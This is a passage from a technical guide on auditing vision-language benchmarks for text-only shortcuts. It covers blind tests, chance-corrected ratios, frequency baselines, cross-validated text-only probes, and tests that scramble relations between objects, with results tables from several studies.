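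For a blind run, the auditor should delete the image file and any copies, including versions in other formats. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved the color values of a playing card as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's width or height. They told Astra to use no tools except to read the file. The model still guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. After the run, the auditor should check the record of the model's actions for any attempt to find the image elsewhere, such as on the internet.

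### Correcting the ratio for chance

The ratio that Asadi and colleagues use doesn't account for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of yes/no questions with the images and 50% without them. The ratio is 50/70, or 71%, which makes it look as if the model hardly needs the images. But tossing a coin would also give 50%, so the score without images shows no ability to answer from the text.

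Subtracting the chance level from both scores solves this problem:

corrected ratio = (blind score − chance) / (sighted score − chance)

In the example, the corrected ratio is (50 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0. A value of 1 would mean the model did as well without the images as with them.

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly (47.9%) without images and scored 76.0% with them. The ratio of the two scores is 63%. Asadi and colleagues describe the benchmark as having four options per question, so chance is 25%, and subtracting it from both scores gives a corrected ratio of 22.9/51, or about 45%. MMMU-Pro also has a version with up to ten options. If the scores came from that version, chance would be about 10% and the corrected ratio about 57%. An auditor should therefore check how many options the model saw and whether the number was the same in both runs.

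The next table applies the correction to the nine model-benchmark pairs for which *Mirage* gives exact counts. It uses a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
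| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

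The correction lowers every figure, but all nine blind scores remain well above chance, so the study's main finding still holds. The comparison between medical and general benchmarks is less certain. All 430 VQA-RAD questions are yes/no, so random guessing alone gives a high plain ratio. This could partly explain the higher figures for medical benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to the nature of medical questions.

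The correction can also separate benchmarks with similar plain ratios. Ye and colleagues tested a small model on BLINK, a collection of visual perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which contains mathematics problems with diagrams. The plain ratios were 83% for BLINK and 85% for MathVerse, but the corrected ratios were 27% and 66%. The two BLINK figures imply that the model's score with images was only about 1.3 times the chance level, so the plain ratio for BLINK was high mainly because the model did poorly even with the images.

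The corrected ratio becomes unreliable when the score with images is close to chance, because a small change in either that score or the score without images can change the ratio a lot. If the score with images is at or below chance, the ratio has no useful meaning. The auditor should therefore always publish both scores with the ratio.

### When a model repeats a common answer

Even a blind score well above chance doesn't prove that the model worked anything out from the question. A 3D reasoning benchmark from October 2026 shows why. It has thirteen kinds of question about computer-generated objects and scenes, most of them about objects built from 10 to 15 blocks. The researchers tested three open models with and without the images. The table covers six kinds of question and includes the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

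| Question | Most common answer | Qwen3.5-27B, with / without | Gemma4-31B, with / without | GLM-4.6V-Flash, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visible floors | 43% | 71.8% / 43.0% | 61.0% / 43.0% | 61.2% / 43.0% |
| Whether blocks of a color connect | 51% | 55.2% / 51.0% | 61.4% / 51.0% | 53.0% / 51.0% |
| Whether the outline is symmetric | 58% | 57.0% / 57.0% | 56.0% / 56.0% | 58.0% / 58.0% |
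| Whether a column exceeds a given height | 77% | 89.6% / 77.0% | 83.0% / 23.0% | 78.0% / 23.0% |
| Number of colors | 24% | 45.2% / 0.0% | 52.8% / 0.0% | 38.2% / 22.0% |
| Number of blocks | 34% | 39.8% / 0.0% | 35.0% / 0.0% | 22.2% / 34.0% |

Without the images, all three models answered "3" to every question about floors, which was right 43% of the time. On the questions about columns, Qwen always gave the more common of the two answers and scored 77%, while Gemma and GLM always gave the other one and scored 23%. The vision gap was therefore 60 points for Gemma and less than 13 for Qwen, even though neither model's answers without the images depended on the individual question. GLM counted blocks more accurately without the images than with them, because it always answered "10", the most common correct answer.

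Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. The column questions have two possible answers, so Qwen's corrected ratio is still (77 − 50) / (89.6 − 50), or 68%. Subtracting the frequency baseline of 77% instead gives a ratio of zero. The frequency baseline is the better comparison when an answer key is lopsided. The auditor should also count how often the model gave each answer, since a single repeated answer is easy to spot.

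The same researchers made the block-counting question multiple-choice and deliberately put the right answer third every time. Gemma scored 78% with the images and 100% without them, because in the blind run it always chose the third option. Letting the models reason before answering weakened these habits. The models' average blind score fell from 81% to 55% on the multiple-choice question and from 43% to 32% on the question about floors. The questions were the same, so a lower blind score doesn't always mean that questions have become harder to guess.

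Very high blind scores need the same check. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models averaged 95% on questions about ordinary scenes when noise replaced the images, and did much worse on questions about counterintuitive scenes. Some of the questions asked whether a scene contained anything unusual. If the right answer for an ordinary scene is always "no", a model that says "no" every time will get all of those questions right.

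### Blind tests as filters

Some benchmark builders use blind tests to decide which questions to keep. The 2024 paper *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced MMStar, which draws its questions from six older benchmarks. MMStar's builders ran eight language models on the questions without the images, dropped every question that more than two models got right, and had people review the rest. The final benchmark has 1,500 questions.

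MMMU-Pro gave each MMMU question, without its images, to four open language models ten times each. It removed the question if at least three of the models got it right in more than half of their attempts. It also added more wrong options to make guessing harder.

Filters like these show only what the chosen models could do at the time. A newer model may have learned a fact that the old ones hadn't, or be better at ruling out wrong options. The questions may also be in its training data, since the filtered benchmark is public. Both filters also left in some questions that one or two of the models could already answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro later got nearly half of the MMMU-Pro questions (858 of 1,730) right without images.

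But newer models don't always do better in a blind test. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks in the earlier table, though it scored higher on all of them with images. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that the latest model will catch everything an older one would. Asadi and colleagues' filter, B-Clean, runs a new blind test on every model in the comparison.

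Some recent benchmarks are much less open to shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 522 tasks that ask for an inference from an image or video, such as why someone stopped chasing a bus. People wrote the questions, and models answer in free text. A second model grades each answer against a list of requirements and gives credit only if the answer meets all of them.

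GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on these tasks, and 6.6% with the images and videos removed. Its blind score was 2.4% on the image tasks and 11.7% on the video tasks. Guo and colleagues ran the blind test three times, and the model passed only four tasks in all three runs. Most of its successes came on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up details to support it. Open-ended answers leave less room for lucky guesses, which probably explains much of the difference from MMMU-Pro. The result therefore doesn't show that late-2026 models have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions without the image.

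## Training a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions

A blind test runs a model without further training, so it finds only the cues that the model can already use. A model that has never seen VSI-Bench can't have learned that 2 is the usual answer to its counting questions. It could learn this from a small number of similar questions, and developers adjust their training data to do well on popular benchmarks.

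Brown and colleagues showed how much a blind test can miss. They used the question templates from VSI-Bench to write 10,000 new questions about indoor scenes outside the benchmark, then trained an open video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. The table shows the model's scores on VSI-Bench.

| | With video | Without video | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
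| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |

Before training, the model's blind score was 8 points below the frequency baseline of 34.0%, so a blind test would have given little warning of shortcuts. Training raised the score with video by 20.4 points and the score without video by 18.8. The gain with video is therefore weak evidence of better spatial reasoning, because the model improved almost as much when it couldn't see the rooms. It may still have used the videos when it had them.

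An auditor can look for such patterns by training a text-only probe.

### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so the probe has to learn from the test questions. Brown and colleagues recommend this even when separate training data exists, because a probe trained on other data could miss patterns that come from how the builders sampled and filtered the test set.

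A probe that trained and tested on the same questions could simply memorize the answers. The Test-set Stress-Test avoids this with a standard method called cross-validation:

1. The auditor splits the benchmark into five equal parts, called folds.
2. A language model trains on the questions, options and answers in four of the folds. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B, an open text-only model, and train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.
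3. The trained model answers the questions in the fifth fold.
4. The auditor starts again from the original model and holds out a different fold, until every fold has had its turn.

With the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, each round trains on 4,104 questions and tests on 1,026. At the end, the auditor has one answer to every question, always from a model that hadn't trained on that question. From these answers come three measures:

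benchmark score = average credit over all the held-out answers

s(x) = the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer to question x when x was held out

gain = benchmark score − score of the same model before training

The gain from training separates patterns in the benchmark from knowledge that the model already had. Suppose a trained probe scores 50% on two benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 48% on the first and 30% on the second. On the first, the model could answer almost as many questions before training, using general knowledge or obvious hints. On the second, the probe learned something from the benchmark's own questions that raised its score by 20 points.

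The bias score s(x) rates each question individually, so a builder can later use it to choose which ones to delete. Its meaning depends on the number of options. A score of 0.5 is at chance on a yes/no question but well above chance on a question with five options. A high s(x) can also reflect prior knowledge. To check this, the auditor can compare it with the probability the model gave to the same answer before it was trained on the benchmark.

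### Results on five benchmarks

The table shows the gains that Brown and colleagues report in the current version of their paper, from October 2026.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Mostly templates | +17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Templates | +13.1 points |
| MMStar | Filtered selection from older benchmarks | +5.4 points |
| VideoMME | No fixed templates | +4.1 points |
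| MMMU | No fixed templates | −0.7 points |

MMStar serves as a control because its builders had already filtered it with blind tests. The probe still gained 5.4 points on it, so the 4.1-point gain on VideoMME is weak evidence that VideoMME has a special problem. The gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are more than twice the gain on MMStar.

Part of the gain on MMStar could come from the filter. When builders delete the questions that language models got right, they also delete some that the models got right by luck, which can push the score of a similar untrained model below chance. If training only brought that score back to chance, it would look like a gain even though the probe had learned nothing useful.

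The MMMU results show why an audit needs both a blind test and a probe. Training on MMMU's questions didn't help, probably because exam questions from many subjects have few patterns in common. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. A gain near zero means that the probe learned little new from the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much a model could already answer from the text.

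### Finding the cue with a random forest

Testing with a language model can show that a benchmark's text gives away answers, but not which cues give them away. Brown and colleagues therefore built another version of the test with a random forest, a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by simple properties, called features, such as the question type or the objects mentioned.

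The designer chooses these features to match suspected shortcuts. For questions about which of several objects is closest, one feature is how often each option's object was correct in the training folds. For questions about the order in which objects appear, one feature is how often each object came early or late in the correct answers. The forest trains in minutes or less on an ordinary processor, so a designer can retrain it after every change to the benchmark.

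After training, the designer can look at each feature's importance, which is the share of the forest's total improvement that came from sorting questions by that feature. For VSI-Bench questions about the longest side of an object, the average size of that kind of object had an importance of 0.968 out of 1, so the forest relied mostly on the object's usual size.

The questions with the highest s(x) fit this explanation, since they asked about objects that vary little in size, such as dishwashers and beds. The designer can therefore either drop these objects or find examples that vary more in size.

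Feature importances are easy to misread when features overlap. The name of the object matters despite its importance of only 0.009, because it determines which average the forest uses. Its importance is low because that average already contains most of the information the name could provide. A designer should check the forest's score before the importances, which always add up to 1, even when the forest predicts badly.

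This version of the test works best on template benchmarks, where a program can easily extract the objects and relations from each sentence. Useful features are much harder to define for MMMU or VideoMME. Even on a template benchmark, the forest can find only the kinds of pattern that its features describe.

### How the probe itself can go wrong

VSI-Bench has several questions about each video. Suppose one question asks in what order a door, a sofa, a lamp and a clock first appear, and another asks the same about the sofa, the lamp, the clock and a bin. If the probe is trained on the first question and tested on the second, its training data already includes most of the answer. But that information is about one room and won't help with new videos.

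To prevent this, the auditor can use grouped folds, which keep all the questions about a scene together. When Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench, the random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Its lead over the frequency baseline shrank from 9.0 points to 4.8, so almost half of that lead had come from splitting scenes across folds. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0, which suggests that it had mostly learned patterns that hold across scenes. In other benchmarks, the auditor may need to group questions by image, patient or source document.

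Features can also contain the answer to a held-out question, a problem known as label leakage. Suppose a designer calculates the average size of each kind of object from the whole benchmark before splitting it into folds. If only one question mentions a piano, the average for pianos is the answer to that question. If four questions do, the held-out answer still has a quarter of the weight in the average. The designer should recalculate such features in each round, using only the training folds.

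A permutation check can reveal this mistake. The auditor shuffles the answers among questions of the same type, recalculates the features and reruns the whole test. Shuffling destroys any real connection between the text and the answers, so the probe should do no better than the frequency baseline. If it still does clearly better, its features probably contain the held-out answers.

Part of the gain can also come from learning the answer format. Suppose an untrained model chooses the right option for 40 of 100 questions, but writes ten of those answers in a form the scoring script doesn't accept. Its score is 30%. After training, it makes the same choices in the right format and scores 40%, a gain of ten points even though it has learned no new shortcut. On CV-Bench, the gain was either 13.1 or 18.4 points, depending on how Brown and colleagues handled the answer format. For multiple-choice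 questions, an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, both before and after training.

The choice of probe also affects the measured gain. In the first version of their paper, Brown and colleagues used a newer language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reported gains of 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench, 6.4 on VideoMME and 8.6 on MMMU. All four results are lower in the current version, with a slight loss on MMMU. The two versions also used different numbers of VSI-Bench questions, so the language model may not be the only reason for the change. An auditor should report the probe and its settings along with the gain, and avoid comparing gains from audits that used different probes or settings.

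No single kind of probe scores highest on every benchmark. In that first version, the random forest scored 75.5% on CV-Bench and the language model 73.4%, but on VSI-Bench the language model scored 56.4% and the random forest 43.5%. A probe's score is therefore only a lower bound on the accuracy achievable from the text alone.

Any text-only score also needs a comparison with simple rules. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, without the images and without training it on the questions. It got 55.3% of its answers right, beating two of the models that had the images, but always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%.

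Lotfinia and colleagues found that the model answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about whether a finding was present. It therefore scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the right answer was always "yes", but only 46.4% on 1,400 others with a more even mix of answers.

### A chest X-ray benchmark that a text-only model could learn

If a benchmark includes training questions, the auditor can train a probe on them and test it on the official test set. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies.

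GPT-4o wrote the questions in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. The builders chose this method so that the model wouldn't misread an image and invent findings. They then checked the questions' format, removed near-duplicates and had radiologists review samples for medical accuracy. Like any review of single questions, these checks can miss patterns that appear only across the whole benchmark.

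Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 of the roughly 573,000 public training questions and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on the remaining text. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. The researchers then tested it on the public test questions and a private set.

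The text-only model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although it had never received an X-ray, its explanations for its answers were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

The human readers in Pal and colleagues' study were three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. On 200 randomly chosen cases, they scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, an average of 70.9%. Unlike the text-only model, they hadn't trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The model had learned how the benchmark's questions relate to their answers, which is a different skill from reading X-rays.

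The result also weakens an earlier claim about the benchmark. Pal and colleagues had tested MedGemma, a medical model that does receive the images, on the same 200 cases. It scored 83.84%, which they described as a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance. MedGemma may well have used the X-rays, but if a model can beat the residents without any images, outscoring them on this benchmark isn't enough to show skill at reading X-rays.

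The result doesn't show how much the text-only model learned from the training questions and how much medicine it already knew. To separate the two, the auditor would also need the model's score before training, as in the Test-set Stress-Test.

### From the options alone to the full question

An auditor can also add the parts of a question one at a time, to see how much each adds to the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *MedQA-MM* (September 2026) with 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of 13 open-model configurations, which count some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. None had extra training for the audit. Chance accuracy was about 22%.

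| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Options and image | 43.84% |
| Options and question | 53.96% |
| Options, question and image | 62.63% |

Given only the answer options, the models scored almost 8 points above chance. Adding the question raised the score by another 24.3 points, and then adding the image raised it by 8.7. Without the image, the models kept about 79% of their full above-chance score.

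The image can add more than those 8.7 points. When the models had only the options, adding the image raised their score by 14.1 points. The question and the image often point to the same answer, so whichever is added second seems to contribute less.

Wang and colleagues also trained two text-only probes and tested them on 3,743 held-out questions. The first received only the answer options, facts about them such as their length, and the name of each question's source benchmark, and it scored 38.12%. The second also received the question and scored 53.75%. The researchers split the questions into training and test sets before making several versions of each training question with different prompts, so versions of one question couldn't end up in both sets.

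| Benchmark | Chance | Probe with options only | Probe with question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS | 17.24% | 32.96% | 87.78% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 24.95% | 51.66% | 70.16% |
| NEJM Image Challenge | 20.00% | 34.49% | 56.12% |
| MedThinkVQA | 20.00% | 57.78% | 54.72% |
| MMMU, medical part | 25.95% | 33.93% | 47.67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20.00% | 26.46% | 34.36% |

The overall averages combine benchmarks with very different results. Without an image, the probe given the question and options was right almost nine times out of ten on AMBOSS and about a third of the time on MedXpertQA-MM. An auditor who combines several benchmarks should therefore report the results for each one separately.

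On MedThinkVQA, the probe given only the answer options scored higher than the one also given the question. Adding the question can't lower the best achievable score, so the second probe must have missed some cues, which is another reason to treat a probe's score as a lower bound. The two probes used different language models and training data, and only the first was given the benchmark's name.

A probe can learn a cue that ordinary models don't use, so the researchers also edited the options to measure the effect on existing models. They took 306 questions in which the correct option was the longest and used GPT-5.4 to lengthen one or two of the wrong options. They left the question, image and correct option unchanged. Average accuracy across 17 model configurations fell by 6.58 points.

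The new mistakes suggest that length was an important reason. After the edits, the models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder in general, the mistakes should have spread across all the wrong options. The new wording may also have made the edited options more believable, so length may not explain the whole effect. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which is too little to rule out chance.

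Some cues are inside the image, where no text-only probe can find them. Wang and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to screen 13,940 images. It flagged 5,645 cases of visible text, 4,970 of arrows, circles or other added markings, and 955 of medical devices or materials, such as tubes and implants. For example, a label might name the disease, or an implant might reveal an earlier treatment.

Most of these flags don't mean a question is faulty. An arrow may show which part of the image the question is about, and a tube may be what the model has to identify. A closer check found 65 cases in which visible text gave away the answer or strongly narrowed it down. Of 1,347 possible cases involving devices or materials, the researchers confirmed nine as likely shortcuts and judged 48 borderline.

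To test the effect of added markings, they removed them from 200 images and ran the models on both versions. Without the markings, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75 points of accuracy and GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55. Some other models often mentioned the markings in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, so a model that mentions an arrow doesn't necessarily need it to find the answer.

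## Removing the relations between objects

A model may rely on the image to answer a question but ignore how the objects in it are related. Suppose a benchmark asks "Is the man riding the horse?" about 200 photographs. Half of them show both a man and a horse, and in 80 of those the man is riding the horse. The other half are missing the man, the horse or both, so the answer is "no". Without the photographs, a model can score 60% by always answering "no". A model that answers "yes" whenever it detects a man and a horse scores 90%, although it never checks whether the man is riding. A blind test would show a vision gap of 30 points but would not reveal this shortcut.

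To detect this shortcut, the auditor keeps the objects and removes or scrambles the relations between them. If the score barely changes, a list of objects may be enough to answer most questions. The auditor can make this change in four places, each with a side effect that can distort the result.

| Where the auditor intervenes | Example | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Swap "dog" and "tree" in "the dog is behind the tree" | The new sentence may sound wrong |
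| Image | Redraw a diagram without its arrow, or cut up a photograph | The picture may be unlike any the model has trained on |
| Scene graph | Replace the true relations with a detector's guesses | The score also depends on the detector |
| Model | Switch off the part that combines objects or frames | The model may get worse in other ways too |

### Scrambling the wording

In many tests, a vision-language model must find a photograph's caption among thousands of others. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In a separate run, they cut each photograph into nine pieces and shuffled them.

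BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of the normal photographs, but for only 69.0% with shuffled words and 59.4% with shuffled pieces. CLIP, a widely used model that rates how well a caption fits an image, fell from 50.3% to 34.1% and 28.4%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe most such losses as marginal, which is too generous for CLIP, since it lost about a third of its score with shuffled words and over 40% with shuffled pieces. Both models still scored far above chance, which is about one in 5,000. Few captions in the collection mention the same objects, so a model can often find the right one without knowing what the objects are doing.

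Shuffling also leaves some of the relation in place, because the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" suggest a horse eating grass whatever their order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a more direct test, ARO. Its relation part has 23,937 images, each with a correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the two objects swapped. CLIP and BLIP both scored 59%, where chance is 50%. Another part gives a COCO caption and four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%.

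The researchers then trained CLIP further on captions with swapped words. The new model, NegCLIP, scored about 80% on the relation test and 86% on the scrambled COCO captions, where CLIP had scored 46%.

These gains may not reflect better understanding of relations, because anyone can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that a blind captioning model, which received zeros in place of the image information, scored 86.2% on the relation test and 98.7% on the scrambled COCO captions, beating NegCLIP on both. The version with images scored 86.6% on the relation test, a vision gap of 0.4 points.

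The results for individual relations fit this explanation. NegCLIP got 99% of the "wearing" cases right, where the wrong caption might be "the shirt is wearing the man". But "the mug is to the left of the plate" is as believable as the reverse. All six models that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested scored between 49% and 52% on "to the left of" and "to the right of".

Those two relations make up about 65% of the cases, but the failure has little effect on the overall score because each of the 48 relations gets equal weight. If every case counted equally, NegCLIP couldn't have scored above 68%, even with perfect answers on everything else. An auditor should therefore report each relation's score and number of cases.

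*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that this weakness was common. The study had two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar, each choose the caption it rated higher. Without the images, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. The wrong captions in those tasks included "A gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" and "olives and grapes inside a plate".

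To build a replacement, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for wrong captions that made sense, such as a man "standing" instead of "sitting" in front of a laptop. People then removed any that still fit the photograph. Finally, the researchers balanced the pairs by how the two text-only models rated them. For example, if the correct caption was more plausible by a certain amount in 70 pairs and the wrong one was more plausible by the same amount in 30, they kept 30 of each. After this step, neither plausibility nor grammar indicates which caption is right, but a probe trained on the pairs could still find another cue.

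Training on swapped captions helped much less on the new benchmark, SugarCrepe, than the older tests had suggested. But a high SugarCrepe score isn't necessarily evidence that a model understands relations either. In 3,714 of its 7,512 pairs, the wrong caption only replaces or adds an object, so a model could reject it using a list of the objects in the photograph. Only 1,406 pairs replace a relation, and an auditor who cares about relations should look at those separately.

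### Swapping the words and the images together

A blind model can succeed on ARO because each question has only one image. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by pairing two captions with two images. Both captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each fits a different image. Experts wrote all 400 items by hand.

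The model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four ratings per item. From these come three scores:

- The text score gives credit if the model prefers the right caption for both images.
- The image score gives credit if the model prefers the right image for both captions.
- The group score gives credit only if the model earns both of the others.

A blind model always gets a text score of zero. It ranks the same caption higher for both images, so it is wrong about one of them. A model that ignores word order also gets zero, because it gives the two captions equal scores.

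With random ratings, the text and image scores are each 25% on average, because each requires the model to win two independent comparisons. For the group score, both correct pairings have to outrank both wrong ones. The four ratings can be ordered in 24 ways, four of which meet this condition, so the average group score is 4/24, or 16.7%.

Crowd workers had a group score of 85.5%. The best model that Thrush and colleagues tested reached 14.5%, which is below chance. The models' highest text score was 38.0%, and their highest image score was 20.5%. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

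Scores broken down by type of swap are more useful to an auditor. In 26 items, the reordering changes both the objects and the relations, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these was 80.8%, close to the human score of 76.9%. On the 233 items where the swap affects only relation words, CLIP scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. Some items in a test of relations can therefore be much easier than others for a model that mainly recognizes which objects are present.

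Models can also score low for reasons other than failing to understand relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of Winoground items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical text. A model could understand a relation such as "surrounding" and still fail those items.

### Erasing a relation from the image

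An auditor can remove one relation from a computer-generated diagram without changing anything else. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025), a student project at ETH Zurich, used this method on pictures of two to five colored shapes. Arrows connected some pairs of shapes, while others were related only by position. For each picture, the researchers drew a masked version without one randomly chosen shape or relation. They asked one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, multiple-choice questions about both versions.

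| Question | Original | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many shapes there are | 96.7% | 74.1% | −22.6 points |
| Where an arrow points | 92.1% | 76.4% | −15.7 points |
| Which shapes an arrow connects | 51.2% | 50.3% | −0.9 points |
| Whether a shape of a given color is present | 99.5% | 99.3% | −0.2 points |
| Whether a color is present | 96.8% | 97.4% | +0.6 points |
| Whether a shape is present | 80.6% | 82.5% | +1.9 points |
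| Where one shape is relative to another | 61.8% | 64.5% | +2.7 points |

Geetha and colleagues report the two large falls as 23.4 and 17.0, but these are percentages of the original scores, not percentage points. They conclude that the model combines vision with learned habits when it counts shapes or follows arrows, and that it doesn't use vision at all on recognition and position questions, where masking made little difference.

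The experiment doesn't support the claim about bypassing vision. Suppose a picture contains five shapes, the question asks about a green square, and masking removes a blue circle. The answer is the same for both pictures, so a model that reads them accurately should get the same score. Even if masking removes the green square, such a model will still be right as long as the answer key changes with the picture. The researchers generated the questions from each picture's own data, which suggests that the key did change.

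The claim is also unlikely for the shape-and-color questions, because the model got 99.3% of them right. To do that without vision, it would need wording or options that gave away nearly every answer. The claim is more believable for the position questions, where the model got less than two thirds right. A blind test could settle both cases, but the study didn't include one.

The drops in score are also hard to interpret. If the answer key still included the missing shape, a model that correctly counted one shape fewer would be marked wrong. If the key had been updated, the model did count worse in the masked pictures.

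A better version of this test would use two masked copies of each picture, one without the relation that the question asks about and one without an irrelevant relation. A model that uses the relevant relation should change its answer only for the first copy. The auditor would need to record individual answers as well as the overall score.

### Comparing pieces of an image with the whole

It is hard to erase one relation from a photograph, so some researchers cut it up instead. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) calls a visual task local if a few pieces of the image are enough to beat chance. In a global task, a small part of the image gives the model no useful information about the answer. For example, no small part of a drawing shows whether all its lines form one connected structure.

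Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *RCI*, turned this idea into a measure of benchmarks, the Region Comprehension Index. They cut each image into a grid of four or nine pieces and ask a model the same question about each piece. A question counts as right if the model is right about it with at least one piece. The index is:

RCI = 1 − (score with the best piece / score with the full image)

A positive value means the model needs the full image. A value near zero means it does about as well with one piece as with the whole, and a negative value means it does better with the best piece. In tests with nine pieces and the small model Molmo-1B, the index was 0.24 for ChartQA (questions about charts), −0.46 for MMStar and −0.52 for BLINK. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the 13 benchmarks they tested favor local cues.

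This conclusion is doubtful, because the model gets one attempt with the full image but up to nine with the pieces, and the best attempt is chosen using the answer key. Suppose a benchmark has four options per question and a model scores 60% with the full images. Suppose also that the pieces are useless, so the model guesses at random each time.

| | Chance that at least one guess is right | RCI |
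|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% | 1 − 68/60 = −0.14 |
| Nine pieces | 1 − 0.75⁹ = 92% | 1 − 92/60 = −0.54 |

The researchers label any value of −0.30 or lower "strong local", so a benchmark whose questions can't be answered from any single piece would get that label. Real models often repeat an answer from one piece to the next, which makes the effect smaller. The researchers check that the full-image score is above chance, but they don't correct the best piece's score for the extra attempts.

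Extra attempts could help explain why ChartQA and TextVQA, where models write their own answers, have positive values, while most of the multiple-choice benchmarks have clearly negative ones. Lucky guesses are rare when there are no options. The index was similar across three small models, but they all got the same number of attempts, so that doesn't rule out this explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested three of the paper's authors. Their accuracy on ChartQA fell from 93% with the full image to 66% with the best piece, while on BLINK it rose from 46% to 73%. The full image contains everything in the piece, so the 27-point gain on BLINK can't come from extra visual information. The choice of piece may have shown people where to look or hinted at the answer.

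When the researchers cut the images into 25 pieces, the index for AMBER, a set of yes/no questions, rose from about −0.03 to 0.55. They attribute this to the loss of context in such small pieces. But at least one of 25 random yes/no guesses is almost certain to be right, so the model probably either stopped giving valid answers or kept repeating the same one.

To make the comparison fair, an auditor could repeat the test with the same number of pieces from unrelated images. This would show how often the best of several attempts is right by luck. *PCRI*, by Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, uses a similar comparison to rate models instead of benchmarks, and the auditor should check whether the pieces get extra attempts there too.

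Even a fair version of the test would measure how spread out the evidence is, not whether a question needs relations. One of the paper's example questions is where a toy is relative to a dog. Answering it requires relating the two objects, but both fit in a single quarter of the photograph.

### Replacing relations in the scene graph

Template benchmarks come with scene graphs, so an auditor can change the relations in the graph without changing the video. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with STAR. Their system turns each question into steps, such as finding an object and then looking up what the person did with it. A program runs these steps on the video's scene graph, which also includes actions.

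The researchers started with perfect annotations and replaced them one after another with a model's predictions. The table gives the average across STAR's four question types.

| What the system received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True objects, relations and graph | 100% |
| True objects and relations, predicted graph | 44.0% |
| True objects, detected relations, predicted graph | 38.2% |
| Detected objects and relations, predicted graph | 30.7% |

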